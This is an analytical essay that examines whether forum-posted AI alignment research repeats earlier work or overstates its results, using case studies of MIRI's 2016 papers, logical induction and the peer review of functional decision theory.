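# The rigor objection to forum-based alignment writing: missing literature review and adversarial critique

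## What the objection says and how forum writing gets checked

AI alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of its theoretical work first appears on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and decision-making, founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose early theoretical work shaped much of the site's writing about AI. The Alignment Forum is a members' site for technical alignment posts, all of which also appear on LessWrong. The LessWrong team opened a test version in July 2018 and launched the site that October, according to the *AI Alignment Forum* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

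*Forum writing* here means alignment research or argument posted on one of these sites, or a similar one, without prior review. Critics say that forum writers repeat existing work in statistics, machine learning or economics, claim more than they show, and write for people who already agree. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a progress report on a small conference journal for alignment research, write that some academics find alignment work sloppy and think alignment researchers tend to reinvent the wheel and are unwilling to engage with their strongest critics. They also report alignment researchers' complaints that academic work is slow, incremental and credentialist, and that academics are reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. They saw substantial truth in many of the criticisms on both sides, but thought people often aimed them at the wrong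 targets.

### Three separate charges

Critics usually make the complaints together, but any one of them could be true while the others are false. An author can restate a known theorem accurately or claim far too much for an original one, and a post that only admirers read may still be right.

*Rediscovery* means presenting as new a result or concept that an established literature already contains, whether or not the author knew of it. To show this, a critic needs an earlier publication with the same definition, theorem or mechanism (a similar theme is not enough) and a post that gives it no credit. The charge weakens if the author cited the earlier work or did not need an assumption that the earlier result depended on. A rediscovery may only waste the author's time, but the author may also miss a counterexample in the older literature. *Renaming*, a related fault, means giving a known idea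 a new name, which hides the earlier work from readers who search for it.

*Overstatement* is a conclusion stronger than the cited theorem, experiment or argument supports. For example, one theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average value of an option's possible outcomes. The theorem does not show that a given machine will meet those conditions, so that conclusion needs a further premise. A critic can support the charge of overstatement by finding such a missing premise, or a counterexample that satisfies every stated assumption. The charge fails if the post already included the premise, or if the critic attacked a stronger claim than the author made.

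By the standards of at least one new venue, overstatement is the more serious of these two faults. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) sets out the acceptance criteria for a peer-reviewed journal in the field. The journal does not require strict novelty and will accept good synthesis, but authors must give caveats a prominence that matches their seriousness, in the abstract if necessary.

The charge of a *sympathetic readership* is about the process, not any single post. If it is true, errors that a specialist would spot at once should survive years of friendly discussion. Cases where insiders found a flaw before outsiders did, said so in public and got the author to change the text would be evidence against it. Fierce argument among insiders is weaker evidence, because people can argue for years over details while sharing a mistaken premise.

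### The argument over publishing

David Krueger, who worked on AI safety in a university computer science department, made the best-known short case against staying on the forums. *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) gives a stylised account of his conversations with researchers outside academia. Krueger urged them to write up their work for machine learning venues. They answered that this took a lot of effort and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger asked about people they did not know who might have valuable expertise. They granted the point, but said they did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that their funding should depend on legible output. He added, in what he called a cynical reflection, that not publishing creates a "moat", since newcomers have to come to the author and nobody more skilled arrives to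 trash the work.

This is thin evidence, since it is one person's reconstruction of a few conversations, and Krueger worried more about reach than about error. His commenters raised the rest of the objection. One, who writes for both journals and forums, thought people could very easily see progress in work that referees would have "quickly demolished as duplicative of work you're unaware of". Another had shown LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, and some of them found so little connection to code and mathematics that they could not even call the articles wrong. A third complained that a discussion of "semiotic physics", which applied the study of complex dynamics to language models, went on as though nobody had thought of this before.

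Another LessWrong commenter argued that when a field has no set standards of rigor, personality and celebrity play an outsized part in deciding which research people value. Authors would then have an incentive to announce new directions, coin terminology and use mathematics that impresses without yielding a useful claim. The commenter allowed that people who believe the stakes are enormous may be unwilling to publish just to advance their careers, which could offset this incentive. This is a prediction from incentives, and it needs actual cases to support it.

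Defenders of forum writing first argue that it is faster. One of Krueger's commenters, newly arrived from neuroscience, called waiting for peer review an "insane slowdown" and noted that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas anyone can read the comments under a post. A full-time alignment researcher thought that for some projects, the work of getting into a machine learning conference would at least halve the research done and distort the choice of topic. This researcher also pointed out that academics themselves make results sound misleadingly original and important. A fair assessment of the overstatement charge would therefore compare forum posts with journals as they are.

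The best reply to the argument from cost was that publication is a public good. The author bears the expense and other people get most of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. That seems right, though it leaves open how large the benefit is. The reply to the moat argument was simpler. Anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access.

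Defenders of forum writing also point to its openness and to the lack of another suitable venue. When the Alignment Forum launched, its founders wrote, in a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could now provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. Their questions also belonged to no established academic field. In *An Alignment Journal*, which announced the new journal, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) argued that machine learning conferences serve foundational work badly when it does not improve a benchmark score, and that some kinds of alignment work have no suitable pool of reviewers. They were promoting their journal, but forum authors had long made similar arguments. The shortage of reviewers excuses an author from finding a referee, but not from checking whether statisticians already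 had the theorem.

The objection applies to only part of the field. A reader of Transformer, an AI news publication, responded to a charge of insularity by noting that most scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, publish at main conferences.

### From draft to yearly Review

Checking often begins before a post is public, when the author sends a draft to colleagues. In a January 2023 thread, *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, one of the organisers said that some posts had already received a detailed review in a private document. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said there that he gave feedback privately on work he thought promising, usually papers. He said that public feedback might take ten times the effort, because he would have to write for strangers and hold himself to a higher standard. Private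 review saves effort, but later readers cannot see what the colleagues objected to.

Once the post is up, readers vote on it, and LessWrong encourages them to upvote what they want to see more of. A user's karma is the sum of the votes on their posts and comments, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. The front page ranks posts by karma and age, and moderators choose about three posts a week for a mailing list of more than 30,000 subscribers. A high score therefore shows that established users wanted more such posts, which may be because they checked the proof or because they liked the topic.

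Criticism comes in comments and reply posts. Together these make up *comment critique*, which is public criticism of a post by its readers after it appears. No one assigns the critics, and the author doesn't have to answer them. One participant in the 2023 thread divided reviewing into judging whether the research is worth doing and judging its details, and thought the forums did a lot of the first and little of the second. Shah broadly agreed. He did not expect forum reviewers to engage well with details, partly because typical commenters did not know enough machine learning. But he had written several technical reviews in comments over the previous six months or so, and an author lucky enough to get a reader like that might get a better review than at a conference.

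The Alignment Forum restricts who can post without review. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post and comment without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. A non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately and waits up to three days for a decision on the Forum, with at least one sentence of explanation if it is rejected. Several existing members should be excited by a candidate's work before the candidate becomes a member; working on alignment professionally is not enough. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, the person approving applications listed the usual routes as writing good comments that members promote, attending certain events, or being someone "whose name I recognize" for good alignment work.

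Restricting membership keeps out noise but somewhat narrows the range of critics. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a researcher who had co-written a survey of seventy papers on interpretable machine learning described being refused membership after a long, opaque process and therefore being unable to answer comments on the survey. Under the August 2021 rules, people whose posts are promoted to the forum can join the discussion of their own work. Outsiders can also comment on the LessWrong copy, so they can still criticise a post even though they can't comment on the members' site.

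The last check, LessWrong's Annual Review, comes a year or more later. The site describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process". For about two weeks, users nominate posts from an earlier year by voting for them, and a post with two positive votes goes forward. A month of written reviews follows, and any post with at least one review enters a final vote. Each voter has a limited number of points. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, and a vote of strength 9 uses 45. RobertM, of the site's team, opened the round for 2024 posts with *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), arguing that the community needed to check whether the posts that once excited it still made sense.

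RobertM reported in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) that only 196 of 4,826 posts from 2024, on all subjects, ended with at least one review and a positive vote total; 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted. The design also favours praise. One commenter observed that the process makes no attempt to falsify anything. Another noticed that a critic who writes the first review of a bad post helps it into the final vote. A defender answered that anyone can compare karma with the Review's results to list the posts that were popular but did not last. Even so, the organisers extended the discussion phase, explaining in *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* that the leading posts could use more thorough evaluation, especially critical reviews.

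### What an editor adds

*Outside review* means assessment for a journal, conference or funder by qualified people who do not belong to the author's community. *Peer review* is outside review that a journal or conference organises to decide what to publish. An author submits a manuscript, and an editor (at a conference, an area chair) either rejects it immediately or finds reviewers. The reviewers need not sympathise with the author's research programme. They send in reports, usually anonymously, and the author must revise the paper or explain why it should stand before the editor decides whether to publish it.

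The forums have no equivalent of a journal editor. With an editor, someone other than the author picks the critics, and a paper gets read even if nobody finds it exciting. Under the new alignment journal's plan for its features and policies, also titled *An Alignment Journal* (2026), editors typically invite at most one reviewer suggested by the author. Anonymity lets a junior reviewer be blunt with a senior author, but, according to the plan, it also protects lazy reviewers.

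All this depends on the editor finding reviewers who know the subject, which is hard at scale. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of the submissions, according to slides from its session *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). A participant in the 2023 thread complained that existing venues have few expert reviewers in alignment, so reviews focus on distractions, and that a four-month turnaround counts as good. The same person doubted that feedback from friends could fill the gap, because criticism from people with a different outlook is uncomfortable to receive and takes work to use, so authors will seek too little of it.

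### The choice of cases

Seven disputes offer a way to test the charges. Each has a dated claim, an identifiable error or earlier work, and a recorded reply from the author or a defender. Some concern papers by MIRI staff, included because forum authors built on them. In one, the roles are reversed, and forum readers assessed academic work.

Seven chosen cases cannot show how common rediscovery is in forum posts. They are all prominent claims that somebody thought worth disputing in writing, and ordinary posts are not. The selection therefore leaves out rediscoveries that nobody noticed, as well as sound posts that every reader accepted. If most of the seven involved rediscovery, that would show only that it happens to well-known authors with many readers.

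## Outside experts review MIRI's papers, 2016 to 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced AI among other causes, asked academic computer scientists to assess some of MIRI's recent work. It was deciding how much to give MIRI and had found the research unusually hard to judge. It then published its reasoning and many of the reviews, providing a rare written record of independent opinions on MIRI's mathematics.

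### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy, the funder, wanted to know what an extra hire would contribute, so it asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff. The five were a published conference paper, two preprints, an unfinished draft and a result not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers, along with one or two external reviewers from a group of seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. The unwritten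 result, logical induction, got no external review, partly because MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own assessments.

Four of the five papers concerned *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that a reasoner could in principle prove or refute but has not had time to work out. An example is the claim that some very late digit of pi is a 7. The conference paper dealt with self-reference, specifically how a program could check proofs about a system much like itself, such as its own next version, given that Gödel's theorems prevent a sufficiently strong consistent system from proving its own consistency.

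The review had real strengths as an experiment. The external reviewers answered separate questions about novelty, technical quality, difficulty and significance, and MIRI wrote down its predictions beforehand. But nobody gave the reviewers ordinary conference papers to grade on the same form for comparison, and they knew whose work they were reading. They also read papers and drafts, which people usually prepare more carefully than forum posts. Citation gaps in these papers make similar gaps in posts more likely, but the review did not test that.

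### Nontrivial but unimpressive

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, reviewers and advisers thought the work as a whole was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

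The notable exception was the conference paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which implemented a form of self-reference in a proof-checking system called HOL. Its external reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The paper was also the only one of the five already published in conference proceedings.

One adviser called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research because they expected future AI systems to reason mostly by heuristics rather than by proving theorems. In general, the advisers did not think solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

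Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Many of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, doubted its own ability to judge the research, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. The grant therefore shows little about what Open Philanthropy thought of the mathematics, and the reviews are more useful.

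### Missing references and a gap in a proof

The most detailed criticism concerned *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, one of the preprints. In its setting, a forecaster makes a series of predictions but learns each correct answer only after a delay. The delays can grow without limit, as they would if later questions took longer and longer to compute. The preprint presented an algorithm whose predictions eventually become as good as an ideal forecaster's, provided the ideal forecaster is among the candidates the algorithm can consult.

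In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one external reviewer listed nine papers and theses on learning from delayed feedback, some of which MIRI's researchers had missed. The researchers had also misread one they did cite, a 2013 paper by Joulani, György and Szepesvári, as requiring bounded delays, when its main theorem also covers unbounded ones. The reviewer thought they should have used the existing framework instead of reintroducing it "with unclear notation and definitions".

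That comes close to renaming, but it is not rediscovery. The same reviewer wrote that the preprint's positive result was new to the literature. The preprint also observed that no algorithm can always keep up with the best candidate when delays are unbounded, which the reviewer considered new but trivial.

The second external reviewer of the same preprint knew of no other work on unbounded delays. If the funder had asked only this reviewer, it would not have heard the complaint about missing literature.

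*Inductive Coherence*, the other preprint, described a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that respects certain logical relations between them as the reasoner gets more time. One reviewer said they would ask, as a journal referee, for a comparison with Gold's work on language identification, part of a line of research from the 1960s on what a learner can eventually infer from examples. Another pointed to uncited work on proof complexity and to related methods that also yield probabilities. Neither reviewer said the older work contained MIRI's result.

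The reviewers were more critical of the paper's motivation. The algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and someone who stopped it early would probably have no way to tell how close its current answer was to the final one. One reviewer could not see why these particular properties of a reasoner mattered. The same reviewer looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers and wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

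The reviewer who knew the literature on delays also found several problems in the proof of the preprint's main theorem. One step applied a probability bound that holds only for a fixed number to a random quantity. The reviewer said that this left the validity of the results unestablished, but suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the preprint's authors, posted clarifications, and the authors updated the preprint. This is the best evidence in the case for outside review, because a specialist found a flaw that the authors had not expected anyone to find.

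The reviewers were not always right. The same specialist asked why the preprint ignored the simplest standard method, which weights each candidate forecaster by its past record, but seems to have missed part of the preprint. Soares replied that it contained an example designed to make this method fail. In the example, a coin flip decides the outcome of a whole batch of rounds, the forecaster sees nothing until the batch ends, and each batch is much longer than the one before. After a long batch of heads, the candidate that always predicts heads has by far the best record, so the standard method relies on it for the next batch. A new coin flip decides that batch, so half the time the method is wrong in every round. Giving old results less weight does not help.

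### MIRI's advance prediction

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with almost everything in the harshest review. That reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results on delayed feedback in a day or two. Soares conceded that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples and that MIRI's notation was more unusual than necessary, since "we aren't natives to this subfield". He thought neither preprint was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simplest methods for respecting logical relations and for learning statistical patterns did not fit together. Attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

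Soares had also sent the funder a more general defence before the reviews came in. As Open Philanthropy reported it, MIRI expected that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. He put the chance of a "good" verdict from external reviewers at 20% for *Inductive Coherence*, 8% for the preprint on delays and 10% for the HOL paper.

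If reviewers are about equally likely to give lukewarm reviews to real progress and to a dead end, a funder can learn almost nothing from such a review about which one it is looking at, so the review would not count against the work. That reasoning is sound, but a sceptic who thought the papers weak would also have predicted lukewarm reviews, so the success of that prediction gives MIRI no support. The same reasoning means that the papers could do little to persuade a funder that MIRI was making progress.

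Soares did name some outcomes that would surprise him, which makes his defence testable. He would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did report important problems in a main proof, although the authors say their clarifications resolved them. He would be very surprised if an adviser understood both *Inductive Coherence* and MIRI's reasons for caring about logical uncertainty, and still thought the paper irrelevant to the problem. He expected much the same reactions to the preprint on delays. One adviser concluded that this preprint hardly addressed the obstacles posed by logical uncertainty, but was not sure which obstacles MIRI had in mind, so the review did not quite match the outcome Soares described. The HOL paper got an enthusiastic review, which was better than he had forecast.

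Eliezer Yudkowsky's advance comments, which Soares attached to his reply, are harder to test. Yudkowsky expected useful safety techniques to have simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves. He wrote that a MIRI solution that looked hard marked a place where "we're flailing around". On this view, mathematics can be important even if reviewers find it easy, and impressing them doesn't show that it is useful. That may be true of some research, but it gives technical reviewers very little basis for judging the work. Evidence of its value would have to come from what it led to, and MIRI's candidate for such a result was logical induction.

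### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) appeared in September, the same month as MIRI's replies. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements.

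Traders look for mistakes in the prices. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is sure to collect a dollar, even without knowing what the statement means. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if its prices can't be exploited by any trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one whose computation doesn't grow too quickly from day to day).

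"Logical Induction" proves that a computable reasoner can meet this standard. The proof requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, which guarantees that at some prices the trader makes no trades. It then combines more and more traders each day into a single "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

Many properties follow from this one condition. Prices must converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying a share at a low price and selling it at a high one. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of pi, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. It also learns to recognise true statements of a predictable kind before the theorem prover proves them.

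The result is theoretical. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and their account "ultimately impractical". A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), repeated that the guarantees hold only in the long run or with poor bounds on how long they take. The algorithm also cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about.

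The objection that forum-based alignment writing lacks literature review does not fit the long version of "Logical Induction", which has an extensive section on related work. It traces the problem it addresses to I. J. Good in 1950 and its notion of consistent probabilities to Haim Gaifman in 1964. It takes the idea of a reasoner whom no bookmaker can reliably exploit from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and credits Ian Hacking with trying, in 1967, to relax that idea for reasoners with limited time. It presents its market as an extension of a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock on learning from prediction markets.

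The 2016 paper does not cite earlier work that closely resembles one step in its proof. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed that for any continuous strategy of betting against a forecaster, the forecaster can choose probabilities that keep the strategy from making a profit. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys the methods that grew from this idea, which make predictions by correcting past mistakes. The 2016 paper uses continuity for much the same purpose as the 2005 theorem. But the 2005 theorem concerned outcomes that the forecaster sees one at a time and did not provide a way to reason about every statement in a formal language, so the charge of rediscovery applies to one step in the construction but not to the main result.

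### The second grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had planned to wait longer before reconsidering. The main new evidence was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

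This shows that MIRI could impress an eminent outsider, which the 2016 reviews had left in doubt. But it is the opinion of one person, whom the funder did not name, and one of the qualifications the funder wanted was an interest in AI safety. A search that stops at the first enthusiast is also weak evidence of what a typical expert would think.

Despite the review, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research's value, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, and said that it would not generally make a comparable grant on the strength of such a review alone. But it thought there was now a more robust case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a chance like that, whereas a journal referee, like the one who later assessed MIRI's paper on functional decision theory, has to decide whether the paper's argument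 holds up.

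## Functional decision theory before a journal referee

MIRI's researchers spent years studying what an agent should do when others can predict its choices. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed an answer they considered better than the two leading theories of rational choice. They submitted the paper to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. The referee then published much of the report, so we can compare an outside specialist's complaints with those of forum readers.

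### Newcomb's problem and three theories

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 essay. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, whichever you choose.

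*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats your choice as evidence. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a 2026 LessWrong post, explains that you suppose you have learned what you will choose, then update your beliefs about everything associated with that choice. One-boxers can expect 99% of $1 million, or $990,000. Two-boxers can expect the certain $1,000 plus 1% of $1 million, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and would for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

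In *causal decision theory* (CDT), only the effects of your choice count. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. If the chance that it holds the million is *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends two-boxing whatever *p* is. Its supporters know that two-boxers usually leave with less money, but they reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

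*Functional decision theory* (FDT) treats your decision as the output of a mathematical function. You ask what would happen if that function gave each possible output everywhere it is computed. If the predictor worked by running a model of your decision procedure, a different output would have meant a different prediction. The expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

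EDT gives different advice from CDT and FDT in the "smoking lesion" problem, where an imaginary lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because neither the act nor the function's output affects the lesion.

When the two boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, CDT and EDT recommend taking both because you can see the million. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because an agent whose decision function outputs "take both" would almost certainly be looking at an empty box.

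### The referee's advice

The referee was Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he reports that he advised the journal to accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz found this understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, but he thought a few more rounds would probably have made the paper publishable.

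Schwarz also thought the theory was wrong. Suppose a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting how people will react threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and you know you will never face such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely bother people who would refuse. Schwarz called this kind of recommendation "insane". But he admitted that neither side could prove its case from neutral premises, and he didn't count his disagreement against the paper. He wanted a significant point, clear writing, a correct account of the existing literature and coherent arguments for the main claims, and he thought the paper had only the first.

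### Complaints about scholarship

Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", and that the paper mentioned neither. He also found its criticisms of CDT and EDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, Yudkowsky and Soares faulted EDT over medical cases like the smoking lesion without answering Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who had argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual. They also cited well-known cases against CDT that most causal theorists do not accept as counterexamples.

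The thin reading seems to have caused at least one mistake. David Lewis, James Joyce, Brian Skyrms and other philosophers have worked out CDT in detail. According to Schwarz, the paper ignored almost all of this work and discussed only Judea Pearl's sketchier version. It then claimed that causal theorists imagine an agent's action changing while its decision function stays the same, which would be impossible. Schwarz knew of no causal theorist who held this. When a causal theorist imagines you one-boxing, your decision function recommends one-boxing in the imagined case too. The mistake made CDT look as dependent on impossible suppositions as FDT is.

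### What Gauthier and Fisher proposed

Gauthier tried to derive moral behaviour from self-interest. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the highest utility you can get in practice from dealing with them. Once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even though it restrains you from pursuing your own preferences.

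Fisher, in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, criticized Gauthier's version and developed one he thought more defensible. He judges dispositions from a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. In Newcomb's problem this point comes before the prediction, when it is better to be disposed to one-box, so one-boxing is rational on his theory. Fisher thought intuitions about cases gave no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT, but argued that his own better served the purposes for which people use the idea of rationality.

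Both authors anticipate much of FDT. They judge a choice by how well people disposed to make it would do, with cases like blackmail and cooperation with a twin in mind. FDT adds the idea of evaluating a function. It has no critical point and covers every place where the same function is computed, including inside a predictor or a copy of the agent.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's approach had already called Fisher a loose predecessor. In an earlier LessWrong discussion of *timeless decision theory*, Yudkowsky's forerunner to FDT, a reader posted a link to Fisher's paper, which they had found after about 15 minutes of searching. A defender of timeless decision theory answered that Fisher was working in the same direction but had not quite got there. The defender objected that Fisher's critical point would come too late if the predictor had examined the universe before the agent's birth, and that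 the agent would also need some other decision theory to pick the best disposition, whereas timeless decision theory picks the act directly. The reader replied that Fisher's paper allowed for an earlier critical point. That seems to weaken the first objection, but the second describes a real difference.

The 2017 paper could also have explained this difference in a paragraph, which is roughly what the referee asked for. The charge of rediscovery therefore holds for the idea of judging choices by dispositions, but not for FDT's definition. However, the referee thought the paper had failed to explain the new part of that definition.

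FDT had other predecessors besides these two. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz later grouped FDT with Fisher's theory and a theory that Christopher Meacham considered in 2010. Meacham's agents do what they would earlier have bound themselves to do, which is arguably closer to FDT than anything in Gauthier. A reader of Schwarz's blog added a 1991 paper by John Leslie. Leslie discussed how throwing a stone at a bird ensures that your perfect clone does the same, and he applied the idea to Newcomb's problem.

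Ignorance doesn't fully explain the omissions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an earlier MIRI paper, cites Meacham and an article by Wolfgang Spohn on why causal theorists should one-box. Years before the referee's report, Chappell had told LessWrong readers in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* that Yudkowsky's position was Gauthier's. A MIRI researcher later guessed that the complaints about Gauthier and Fisher were entirely legitimate. Forum readers had found the relevant literature, but nobody could require the authors to use it.

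### Complaints about substance

The most serious substantive objection was to the theory's central supposition, that your decision function has a particular output. A mathematical function's outputs are fixed, so if yours outputs "one-box", supposing that it outputs "two-box" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares accepted this and said that how to do it was an open question. Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing impossible propositions, and explained why one was hard to develop.

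In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If your function had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would therefore be empty and also contain a million dollars. To avoid this, one would have to keep only a few of the supposition's consequences, and the paper gave no rule for choosing which. Suppose FDT recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another. If we imagine the first recommendation changing, may we hold the second fixed? If not, Schwarz noted, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of some other act in a quite different problem.

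This also undermined a claim about Joyce's representation theorem, the CDT version of the theorem linking consistent preferences to maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they could easily adapt it to FDT. Schwarz answered that the theorem's statement begins with two requirements that FDT seems to break. First, the agent's probabilities must remain coherent under a supposition, but an agent who is certain of basic arithmetic cannot coherently suppose something that arithmetic refutes. Second, supposing an act must make it certain that the act occurs, but in the blackmail case, if FDT recommends refusing, the blackmailer probably never makes the threat, so there is nothing to refuse. The claim was clearly overstated, because both requirements are in the theorem that Yudkowsky and Soares cited, and they needed to show that FDT could meet them.

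Yudkowsky and Soares also said repeatedly that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. They limited the claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. A causal theorist would object that the outcome in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Evidential theorists would want to count every correlation. Schwarz could find a definition of "fair" under which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but it was tailored to FDT.

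Schwarz later gave an example called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she thinks you would *two-box* in Newcomb's original problem. Everybody then takes both boxes. People who would have two-boxed in the original leave with $1,001,000, while those who would have one-boxed get $1,000. Schwarz could not see why this was any less fair than the original. One commenter replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and very rarely reward those they judge untrustworthy. This is a good argument for one-boxing habits in the actual world, but it rests on facts about that world, whereas the 2017 paper had presented FDT's superiority as a feature of the theory itself.

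### What forum readers raised

LessWrong readers discussed the report in January 2019, in the thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. They argued mostly about blackmail. One reader dismissed the example, arguing that nobody would blackmail an FDT agent, so the situation could not arise. Another checked the paper and pointed out that it also covers predictors who sometimes make mistakes, so the situation can arise.

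A third, dxu, gave a defence that became well known. dxu argued that if you face blackmail and would refuse to pay, you are probably a hypothetical person whose behaviour the blackmailer is trying to predict, and your refusal protects the real you. A critic in the thread answered that people can't sensibly doubt whether they exist. The critic added that the paper had in any case never stated or defended dxu's assumption, so it was premature to blame philosophers' rigidity for its failure to persuade them. The referee's complaint about missing arguments was similar.

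A commenter on Schwarz's blog pointed out in 2022 that whether FDT recommends paying depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, threatens $100,000 of harm, and always blackmails people who would pay. Refusing is then better on average only if the blackmailer targets fewer than one in 100,000 of the people who would refuse. Schwarz agreed that the answer depended on the odds. But he had specified an extremely reliable blackmailer, and for some such blackmailers FDT still recommends refusing to pay the $1 and being ruined.

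Forum replies mostly discussed the examples and rarely the paper itself. A later post defended FDT's answers on blackmail and Newcomb's problem at length, but set aside the referee's numbered complaints as irrelevant to its purpose. Only the referee seems to have raised the complaint about Joyce's theorem. Spotting that problem required someone who knew the theorem's conditions and had a reason to check them.

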